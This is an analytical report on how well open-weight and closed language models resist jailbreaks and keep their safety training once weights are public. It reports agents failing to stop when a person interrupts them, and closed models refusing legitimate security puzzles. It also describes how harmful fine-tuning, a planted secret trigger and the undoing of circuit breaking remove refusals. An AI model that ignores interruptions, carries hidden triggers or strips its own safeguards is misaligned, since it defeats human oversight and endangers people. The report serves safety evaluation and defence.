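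Speciale also did worse than V3.2 on a test of whether agents stop when a person interrupts them, failing in every case while V3.2 failed in 33%. GPT-5.2 failed in every case too, so the result is only weak evidence that Speciale's training taught it to finish tasks no matter what. GPT-5.2 also carried out fewer dangerous robot instructions than any other model, so ignoring an interruption and accepting a harmful request seem to be separate problems.

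Moonshot's models, by contrast, became more resistant. Successful attacks fell from about 270 in 1,500 attempts against Kimi K2 to 11 against K2.5, and the rate fell in every category. Both are open-weight MoE models, so neither open weights nor an MoE architecture prevents a developer from making a model much more resistant.

Without a jailbreak, Kimi K2 failed on 24.3% of the science questions and K2.5 on 26.7%. Jailbreaks raised K2's failure rate to 37.2% but cut K2.5's to 6.2%. In chemistry, K2.5 failed on plain questions nearly three times as often as K2 (24.7% against 8.9%). K2.5 apparently learned to recognise jailbreaks but not to handle the subject matter more safely. If so, its score of 0.7% reflects how well it recognises five styles of attack, and a new style might succeed much more often. A filter on Moonshot's service could also produce this pattern if the researchers tested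 K2.5 there, and running the downloaded weights would show whether it did.

Experiments on small dense models give better control, though they measure adversarial robustness rather than refusal. Deniz and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with two fine-tuned descendants of each, one trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers and the other with a different method called IDA. Architecture, size and original training were therefore the same within each family. The robustness tests made small wording changes to ordinary tasks. Scores collapsed for the descendants trained on R1's answers in both families. The IDA version of Llama declined only moderately, and the IDA version of Qwen did better than the original.

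Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the R1 descendants' training, which taught them to copy the teacher's answers exactly but never corrected their own, leaving them overconfident and easily disrupted. To look for supporting evidence, they gave each model 50 altered prompts and compared its internal activity with that of the original model. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The R1 descendants scored 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen, while the IDA versions scored 0.83 and 0.53. These results show that R1 training reorganised the models far more than IDA training did, but not that the reorganisation made them fragile. For a comparison of open-weight and closed models, the useful finding is how different post-training alone can make two models that began with identical weights.

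Size matters much less than training once a model is big enough. The Qwen3.5 models share their post-training, and their overall score on aiXamine rises from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but by only three more points between 4 and 27 billion. The 4-billion-parameter version already scores 98.6 for jailbreak robustness, about the same as a version 30 times its size. An open-weight model therefore doesn't need to be as large as a closed flagship to resist these jailbreaks.

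### Mistral's choices, from Mixtral to Large 4

Some developers put less work into refusal than others. According to its launch post for Mixtral, Mistral AI tuned the chat version for careful instruction following, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The company added that preference tuning could also stop the model from producing certain outputs, but it left that work to the people who built products on Mixtral. Mistral AI reported tests of social bias in the post but none of refusal.

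Mistral AI's warning that Mixtral would follow any instruction was a little too strong, since Lai and colleagues and Siddiky both found that it refuses some harmful requests. Still, a developer that gives such a warning has not made refusal a priority. If Mixtral complies with harmful requests more often than GPT-4, that mostly reflects Mistral AI's decisions in 2023 and is very little evidence about MoE models or open weights.

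Mistral AI now advertises a refusal rate of 96.6% for Mistral Large 4. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the figure as an average over JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, while news.at describes it as the refusal rate for malicious requests about cyberattacks. Both accounts could be right if Mistral AI used only the cyber requests from those sets, but otherwise the number covers harmful requests in general.

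The choice of tests makes the 96.6% average less impressive. Most 2026 models already do well on StrongREJECT, and all three test sets are public, so any developer can train on them. If the three tests count equally, one of the scores could also be as low as 89.8%. A low score would matter most on AgentHarm, because its tasks require the model to use tools to do harmful work.

Mixtral and Large 4 are both open-weight MoE models from Mistral AI. Those shared traits can't explain why Mixtral needed a moderating prompt while Mistral AI promotes Large 4 for refusing harmful requests. Because the models are nearly three years apart, comparing them can't separate a change in Mistral AI's priorities from general progress in safety training.

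Mistral AI could provide a much cleaner comparison. It trained Large 4 with reinforcement learning for three more weeks between the preview and the release of the weights, and says this improved coding, defensive cybersecurity and reasoning efficiency. Running the same harmful requests on both versions, with the same safeguards, would show whether the extra training strengthened or weakened refusal. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that the company also planned to let security experts and government authorities test a version with fewer safety restrictions before the release. Comparing that version with the final one could show how much the restrictions achieve.

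### Open weights from a closed developer

OpenAI released both the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the closed GPT-5 in August 2025, so comparing them controls for developer and release date far better than comparing DeepSeek's models with Anthropic's. On aiXamine's jailbreak tests, gpt-oss-120b scores 91.9 and GPT-5 scores 90.2.

If anything, the test conditions favoured GPT-5, which may have run with OpenAI's filters, while gpt-oss-120b ran without any. The comparison can't control for architecture or size because OpenAI hasn't disclosed either for GPT-5.

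The set-up favoured gpt-oss-120b because Deniz and colleagues used it as the general judge for every test without a specialised grader, which seems to include the jailbreak tests. A model that misclassifies a harmful request as harmless may also misclassify its own harmful answer. A second judge agreed closely with it over the whole suite, but that overall agreement could easily hide an error of several points for one model. It is therefore safer to conclude that the two models are about equally resistant than that gpt-oss-120b is slightly better.

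That resistance comes with more refusals of legitimate requests. On aiXamine, gpt-oss-120b refused 27.6% of them, compared with 12.1% for GPT-5. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-120b to be stricter because it can't put a filter around weights that other people run. All the protection then has to be in the model, and a model that relies only on the text of a conversation will refuse more people who have good reasons for asking.

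NIST's DeepSeek evaluation supports the same conclusion, because gpt-oss was one of its four American models. Under jailbreak, the American models responded to 8% of malicious requests and DeepSeek-R1-0528 to 94%. If the 8% is a plain average over the four models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32%, which would require the other three to have refused every request. gpt-oss would then be at least 62 points below DeepSeek-R1-0528, which was released only a few months earlier. Both are open-weight MoE models, so neither openness nor the MoE design can explain a gap of that size.

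In a second comparison within one company, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max had an ASR of 11.1% in ForesightSafety Bench, and its open-weight Qwen3-235B had 8.8%. The difference could easily be due to chance, because five attacks on the same request aren't independent, but there is no sign that the closed model is safer.

These pairs measure resistance to prompts only. They don't show that gpt-oss-120b is as safe as GPT-5 once someone alters the weights.

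### Release date

The closed model GPT-4o and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same jailbreak score on aiXamine, 51.4 and 51.8. GPT-4o first came out in May 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Several other models from that period score about the same.

| Model | Type | Jailbreak robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | closed | 70.5 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | open-weight dense | 56.8 |
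| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight MoE | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open-weight dense | 47.8 |
| Grok 3 | closed | 47.4 |

On this test, a model's age predicts its resistance much better than whether its weights are public. Of the 20 models with the highest overall scores, only six date from before mid-2025. The three closed models among those six average 56.4 and the three open-weight ones 52.1, and Claude-3.5 accounts for all of that difference. The newer models in the top 20, both open-weight and closed, all score between 70.3 and 99.5.

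Comparing models released at different times can make the gap between closed and open-weight models look far larger. Claude-4.5 scores 46.7 points higher than DeepSeek-R1, but Claude-3.5, which is closer to it in age, scores only 18.7 points higher. An evaluator who compared this year's closed flagship with last year's open-weight model would attribute the difference to openness when it is mostly due to age.

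Resistance also rose within each closed family, from 51.4 for GPT-4o to 90.2 for GPT-5, from 70.5 for Claude-3.5 to 98.5 for Claude-4.5, and from 47.4 for Grok 3 to 73.2 for Grok 4. The newer OpenAI and xAI models refused more legitimate requests than their predecessors. GPT-5 refused 12.1% of them, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o, and the figures for the two Grok models are similar. Anthropic's newer model refused fewer than its predecessor, so greater resistance doesn't have to come with more of these refusals.

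In ForesightSafety Bench, newer models were not always more resistant to attack. Kimi and Gemini improved sharply from one generation to the next, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, failed seven times as often under attack as Llama 3.3 from December 2024. The attack success rate for Alibaba's models also rose, from 4.7% for Qwen2.5-72B to 8.8% for Qwen3-235B. Both companies switched from a dense to an MoE model between those releases. That switch may not explain the higher failure rates, since GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 are also MoE models and resisted the same attacks better than either dense model.

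Release date is a proxy for several things that change over time, including how much refusal training developers do and which attacks they already know about. Part of the rise since GPT-4o may come from familiarity with aiXamine's published attacks and requests.

### Safeguards around hosted models

To measure what a filter does, an evaluator needs the same closed model with and without it. Suppose that attacks succeed on a share $a_o$ of requests to an open-weight model and a share $a_c$ of requests to a closed model's bare weights, and that the closed model's filter stops a share $c$ of the successes. The gap that an outsider measures is

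$$a_o - a_c(1-c) = (a_o - a_c) + c \cdot a_c$$

The term in brackets is the part of the gap due to the weights, and $c \cdot a_c$ is the part due to the filter. With $a_o = 20\%$, $a_c = 10\%$ and $c = 80\%$, the gap is 18 percentage points, of which 10 come from the weights and 8 from the filter. An outsider who can test only the public service can measure the total but can't tell how much comes from each.

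CAISI came close to making this measurement in its assessment of GLM-5.2. It ran ExploitBench tasks on closed models with and without system-level safeguards. Without safeguards, it measured the share of possible attack capabilities each model achieved: 40.7% for GPT-5.5, 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. With safeguards on, it counted completed messages instead, so subtracting one result from the other would not give the safeguards' effect.

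The capability scores show how much the filters must block. GLM-5.2 never refused these tasks, so an attacker can use its full capability, a score of 21.4%. For the public version of GPT-5.5 to be less useful to an attacker than GLM-5.2, its safeguards must block at least 47% of what it could otherwise do. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is 44%. With a weaker filter, either closed model would be more dangerous than the open-weight one even though it complies less often. This calculation treats all capabilities as equally valuable to an attacker, which they aren't, but it shows why comparing refusal rates alone can mislead when one model is much more capable.

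A figure published by Mistral AI suggests that refusals have a very large effect on scores. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, the company says that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the low scores, since CAISI found that with system-level safeguards off, the older GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%.

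The claim comes from a commercial competitor, and it doesn't separate filters from refusals trained into the weights. Low Cybench scores also don't clearly show that the safeguards succeeded, because the exercises are puzzles on purpose-built targets and solving them harms nobody. Mistral AI argues that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that closed models' filters block this work. A near-zero score could therefore count as strong protection in a misuse test and as severe over-refusal in a test for security teams.

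Hosting alone doesn't guarantee jailbreak resistance, since some hosted models, such as Grok 4.5, are very cheap to jailbreak by FAR.AI's estimates. Providers also change their filters without notice. Tong and colleagues attribute the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash Preview to both better training and better real-time filtering, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

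### Guard models on self-hosted weights

The operator of an open-weight model can add a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that checks requests, answers or both. In the example above, a guard that stopped 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would cut the open-weight model's ASR from 20% to 4%, compared with 2% for the filtered closed model. The gap would shrink from 18 points to 2, although the open-weight model itself would be no safer.

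A guard's accuracy on a standard test set is a poor basis for judging whether 80% is realistic, because the set contains many requests that the main model would have refused anyway. The guard adds protection only on requests that the model answers, and many of those will be disguised. Checking the answer as well as the request helps, since an answer can be plainly harmful even when the request was encoded or presented as fiction. The evaluator should take the harmful answers that the unguarded model gave and count how many the guard stops. If attackers can see that a guard has blocked them, the evaluator should also repeat the adaptive attacks with the guard in place.

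Mistral AI's Shieldstral, an open-weight guard with 3 billion parameters, checks text and images against a policy that the operator writes in plain language. It runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. Mistral AI reports that it does better than guards up to seven times its size, but that comparison doesn't show how far Shieldstral would lower the ASR of Large 4 or Kimi K3. The extra computation is hardly a reason to leave it out, since Large 4 uses about 17 times as many parameters for each token.

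A published safety rating may not show how much a filter contributed. *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives an older Mistral model with a filter on its answers an overall grade of "Very Good" on a French-language safety benchmark. Without a grade for the same model unfiltered, a reader can't tell whether the filter made a difference. The grades are also broad. In the category for weapons of mass destruction, "Very Good" covers rates of unsafe answers from 0.1% to 15.1%, so a filter could cut the rate from 15% to 1% without changing the grade.

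Guards also block legitimate requests. If the main model refuses a share $r$ of them and the guard blocks a share $f$ of the rest, users lose

$$r + (1-r) \cdot f$$

DeepSeek-R1 refused 8.5% of the legitimate requests on aiXamine. If a guard wrongly blocked a hypothetical 5% of the rest, the total would rise to 13.1%, still less than half the rate for gpt-oss-120b. A permissive model with a good guard may serve honest users better than a strict model without one. However, a guard would probably wrongly block requests written to provoke mistaken refusals more often than ordinary ones.

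Shieldstral gives each item a score that Mistral AI describes as calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 really do break the policy. The operator then chooses the score at which to block. If a missed violation costs $H$ and a wrongly blocked item costs $C$, blocking is worthwhile when the score $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

An operator who considers a missed violation nine times as bad as a mistaken block should block everything the guard scores above 0.1. Near that threshold, about nine in ten blocked items will be legitimate. The scores can become miscalibrated when attackers write text unlike anything in the guard's training data, so the operator should check calibration on real traffic.

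All of this depends on the operator choosing to run the guard. If a bank runs Large 4 behind Shieldstral, its customers can't switch the guard off, and the bank's chatbot may be as well protected as a closed service. But someone who downloads Large 4 to write fraudulent emails won't install the guard.

A guard can nearly close the gap between open-weight and closed models for a careful company's customers, yet leave it unchanged for someone who has the weights and can run the model without the guard. Evaluators should report results with and without the guard.

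### Causes, evidence and confidence

The ratings below concern gaps that evaluators measure with prompts alone.

| Possible cause | Main evidence | Confidence that it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | DeepSeek-V3.2 and Speciale differ by 36 points with the same architecture; Kimi K2 and K2.5 differ by 17 | High, though the responsible part of the training is unknown |
| Developer's priorities | Mistral AI tuned Mixtral to follow instructions; gpt-oss probably resisted NIST's jailbreak far better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 | High for Mixtral, medium for current models |
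| Release date | Older models score 47 to 71 on aiXamine and newer ones 70 to 99.5, but Llama and Qwen got worse in ForesightSafety Bench | Medium, as a stand-in for training and known attacks |
| Hosted safeguards | Closed models scored near zero on Cybench, according to Mistral AI; CAISI's tests with and without safeguards use different measures | Medium to high for cyber tasks, with the size uncertain |
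| Open weights in themselves | gpt-oss-120b matches GPT-5; Qwen3-235B does no worse than the closed Qwen3-Max | Low |
| MoE design | Dense and MoE versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 score within a point of each other, but the Qwen3 pair differs by 20 points | Low |
| Model size | Qwen3.5 models from 4 to 122 billion parameters resist jailbreaks about equally well | Low above about 4 billion parameters |

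## Judging how long safety training lasts once weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over the refusal behaviour it trained into them. Judging how long that behaviour will last requires answering three questions. Does refusal wear off by accident when an honest user fine-tunes the model? Can someone remove it on purpose, and what resources would that take? Once the model no longer refuses, does it contain enough knowledge to help someone cause serious harm?

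A hospital fine-tuning a model on its own letters mainly needs the answer about accidents. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs the other two more, because it can't stop anyone from attacking the refusal training. A model could lose all its refusals in an afternoon and still know too little virology to help anyone make a weapon.

### Accidental loss during ordinary fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. They sent the models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and counted the answers that a GPT-4 grader gave the worst score on a five-point scale.

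| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, Llama 2 gave 53 harmful answers, up from one before, even though nobody had tried to make it less safe. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse.

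Forgetting probably doesn't fully explain why fine-tuning weakens safety training, because adding reminders to the fine-tuning data helped only partly. Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples lowered it no further, and at 22.1% the rate was still four times what it had been before fine-tuning.

Protection against requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning also weakened more than other protection in every fine-tuning run on harmless data. A company that checks its fine-tuned model with only a few questions about bombs could miss this loss.

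GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, so its refusals eroded inside OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, where OpenAI ran the training and kept the weights, and the customer supplied only the data. Screening the data can't prevent this erosion when the data is harmless. Screening didn't stop deliberate attempts either. One small set of examples that no moderation tool flagged raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Qi and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing, and today's services may be stricter. Still, a good refusal score for a closed model doesn't apply to versions its customers have fine-tuned.

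Retesting a model after fine-tuning will catch accidental loss of safety training but may miss sabotage. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests but to 63.3% of requests that contained a secret trigger. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger can't rule out such a trigger with ordinary test requests.

### Routing drift and SafeMoE

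Fine-tuning an MoE model can change which experts process a harmful request, as well as the experts themselves. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, call this change safety routing drift. For one request in one layer with $N$ experts, they measure it as

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the weight that the original router gives to expert $i$, and $q_i$ is the weight after fine-tuning. If the weights stay the same, the drift is 0. Suppose a layer has two experts, and the original router gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If fine-tuning evens these out to 0.5 each, the drift is $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$. If fine-tuning swaps them, the drift is about 0.83.

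In three small MoE models, routing drift and unsafe answers increased together during training, even when the training data was harmless. Harmful data increased both much more. This correlation is weak evidence that drift causes unsafe answers, because anything that changes steadily during training would also correlate with them. A better test is to keep the routing fixed and check whether the models still refuse unsafe requests.

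SafeMoE, the method Kim and colleagues propose, does this by penalizing drift. Before fine-tuning, the user records how the original model routes 100 harmful requests. Fine-tuning then runs as usual, except that at intervals a correction pulls the routing of those requests back towards the record. In OLMoE, the small research model, the corrections added about 2% to training time.

The table shows results for five larger models after fine-tuning on purely harmful data. The unsafe-answer figure is the percentage of responses to JailbreakBench requests that a classifier judged unsafe. The knowledge score is the percentage of 570 general questions answered correctly.

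| Model | Unsafe answers: original | Fine-tuned | With SafeMoE | Knowledge: original | Fine-tuned | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 | 78.9 | 66.5 | 78.4 |

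The effect is too large to be due to chance. It also held on a second set of harmful requests, where OLMoE's unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 79.7% after fine-tuning but only to 6.3% with SafeMoE. The weakest result came from training OLMoE to write database queries on data that included some harmful examples, where 17% of answers were unsafe with SafeMoE and 64% without it.

Kim and colleagues conclude that routing is central to the safety of MoE models. Their best evidence is a run in which fine-tuning changed all of OLMoE's parameters, including the experts, and the penalty on routing drift still cut unsafe answers from 58% to 2%. But the penalty adjusts the whole model, not just the routers. A router chooses experts based on the model's internal activity, so keeping its choices stable also keeps that activity roughly stable, and this might be what preserves refusal. Applying a similar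 penalty to a dense model's internal activity would help settle the question.

The results also do not show that MoE models lose refusal more easily than dense ones, because all eight models in the study are MoE models. Llama 2, a dense model, also lost its refusals after fine-tuning.

SafeMoE only works if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use it. A company could use it when adapting gpt-oss to its own documents, and a fine-tuning service could impose it on customers. Someone who downloads the weights to remove refusal will leave it out. RASA, the 2026 method that retrains the experts involved in successful jailbreaks, also works on routing, but its published gains are against jailbreaks, not against retraining.

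### Removing refusal on purpose

Deliberate fine-tuning removes safety training cheaply and thoroughly. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% for less than $0.20, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to about 80%. Three years later, both models are outdated, but newer ones have done no better. The five larger models that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful data all gave unsafe answers to at least two thirds of requests. OpenAI staff also removed safety training from their own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before its release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%.

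Removing refusals sometimes damages a model. Mixtral 8x22B lost more than 12 points on general knowledge, and gpt-oss-20b lost about eight. Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout lost under one point, which is within the margin of error for 570 questions. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals while maintaining its score on a test of graduate-level science, so a skilled team can avoid the damage. If an evaluator removes refusals clumsily and damages the model, the result is weak evidence of what a better-equipped attacker would get.

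Most people who want an unrestricted model can download one that someone else has already made and shared. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The skill and money needed to remove safeguards therefore protect the public much less than they seem to.

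CAISI describes its prompt-only results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse. How far the true risk exceeds that bound depends on the request. Removing refusals wouldn't help an attacker with the exploit-building tasks, which GLM-5.2 never refused, but an altered copy might answer nearly all of the openly malicious cyber questions. CAISI tested no altered copies, so its report can't show how easily GLM-5.2's refusals can be removed or how much ability the model would keep afterwards.

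CAISI puts GLM-5.2's cyber ability at its release in June 2026 close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model released four months earlier. An altered copy of GLM-5.2 would have roughly the same ability, but its user would face no filter, monitoring or account suspension.

There is less evidence about the largest models. Mixtral 8x22B, the largest model that Kim and colleagues altered, has 141 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 20 times as many. Few individuals own the hardware to run Kimi K3, let alone retrain it. But a group with enough money would only need to succeed once, and could then share the altered weights or rent out access to them.

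### Tamper-resistant training

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to behave well but doesn't prepare it for attackers who change its weights. In tamper-resistant training, the developer also simulates these attacks and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. The developer hopes that real attackers will then need so much data and computing power that most give up.

Tamirisa and colleagues published the best-known method, TAR, in 2024. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite two studies in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They found it too expensive and delicate to include in their own experiments. They also report that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.

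O'Brien and colleagues tested a different method, circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous text no longer produces the same internal activity as before. This stops the model from using its knowledge of the subject. Circuit breaking worked well against attacks that used only prompts, but its protection soon disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia text that contained nothing about biological threats.

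A likely reason is that circuit breaking, like other methods applied late in training, suppresses knowledge without erasing it. The attacker then only has to undo the suppression rather than teach the model virology, and even unrelated training can undo it by accident.

The number of steps a safeguard survives is also easy to misread. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run many more, and that the extra steps cost very little. A method that survives 500 steps may therefore be only slightly more durable in practice than one that survives 100. The total cost of an attack, including the data, is a more useful measure of durability.

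### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If a model answers a share $c$ of dangerous requests, and a share $k$ of those answers are correct and useful, an attacker gets useful help on a share $c \cdot k$ of requests. For example, if $c$ is 5% and $k$ is 60%, the attacker gets useful help on 3% of requests. Removing refusal raises $c$ to nearly 100%, so the attacker gets useful help on nearly 60%. If the model had never learned the subject and $k$ were only 10%, the attacker would get useful help on no more than about 10% of requests even after removing refusal.

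O'Brien and colleagues tried to lower $k$ by filtering a model's training data. They compiled a list of terms connected with biological threats and searched every training document for them. The stricter version of the filter removed any document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model did.

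They then trained several dense models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, but their scores on general knowledge and reasoning didn't drop.

They also still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what the methods applied late in training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary text brought back none of the missing knowledge. The tenfold advantage is over circuit breaking and figures from earlier papers, as the comparison did not include TAR.

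It is unclear whether 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is a long enough test. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which many people could afford, and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. Attackers may have more trouble finding good text. The fine-tuning data came from WMDP, a research collection whose texts and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and even WMDP is a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting truly dangerous material would take more money and expertise, though they don't know how much material an attacker would need.

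However, when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking to filtering stopped models from using the passages, but every defence the researchers tested failed when they combined the passages with fine-tuning. They note that someone who can find the passage needs the model less. That is true of a single fact, but a model might still help by explaining the passage or combining it with others.

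The measurements also need some caution. The tests were multiple-choice, and always picking the longest answer on the original version would score 46%. The researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a format in which the model can't compare the options. The results held up, but the tests measured factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

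### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Precise facts about a particular virus appear in a small part of the training data, so a developer can leave out those documents and still have a model that writes good contracts and fixes spreadsheets. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why filtering worked for biological threats but hasn't reliably worked against toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests. A model doesn't need specific documents to learn to be rude or obliging. The researchers examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data, so filtering can't replace refusal training.

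Hacking is a harder case for filtering, because the knowledge needed to exploit a flaw in a program overlaps with the knowledge needed to find and repair it. Casper and colleagues list whether filtering works against cyberattacks as an open question, but there is some evidence that it may help less here. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a good approach. If a model fails for lack of general skill, the next version will probably gain that skill from ordinary training in software work, even if its developer filters out texts on hacking.

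Even in biology, mild filtering may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several biology data sets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found no clear difference in biology. This is compatible with the results for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, because a fact that appears in 20 documents will still appear in about ten after such a cut, and a large model may need only a few.

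### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous others could make it. Wallace and colleagues removed its refusals and then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

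Testing only the released version of a model can understate how much dangerous knowledge it contains. One biology test, for example, asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

To argue for release, OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already rated below "High", the level at which a model could give novices real help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the rest. It scored below o3 on every hacking test, and neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company's Safety Advisory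 Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field.

SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on them, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a web browser. The altered model was therefore below o3 on OpenAI's tests but not on SecureBio's. There is still a case for release, since o3 was itself below High, but the safety margin looks thinner.

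The argument also assumes that OpenAI came close to the worst case. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why it may not have. Their training data was small, their software tools were simple, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. An attacker could also try adding back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out, or run the model many times on the same problem. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level hacking puzzles. That many tries would probably expose an attack on a live system, but someone searching public source code for flaws could make them unnoticed.

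OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI hadn't altered these models the way it altered gpt-oss. They could probably have scored higher if it had, so gpt-oss probably added less danger than the comparison suggests.

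OpenAI was judging its own product and had a commercial interest in the answer, but its assessment is still a much better basis for a decision than a refusal rate. Many developers haven't followed this precedent. CAISI notes, for example, that Z.ai reported no results of its own on safeguards or cyber ability for GLM-5.2. The conclusion about gpt-oss doesn't carry over to models like GLM-5.2, which is far more capable. CAISI rates its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after gpt-oss.

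### The dispute over release

Both sides of the dispute agree that nobody can take back published weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate what is lost with GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues also report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

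Supporters of open release reply that the freedom to alter a model also makes it useful. Hospitals and governments can run it without sending their data abroad, and no single company decides who may use it. Security teams can benefit too, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 in its own defence. Safety research also depends on open weights. Kim and colleagues could measure routing drift only because they had access to the routers, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

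Much of the disagreement is about what a release should be compared with. If a similar model is already available, one more adds little danger, and this was part of OpenAI's reasoning. But suppose ten developers release models one after another, each scoring 3 points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best model already available. Each developer can truthfully say that its release made little difference, yet together they have raised the highest available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend judging a model's absolute level of danger as well.

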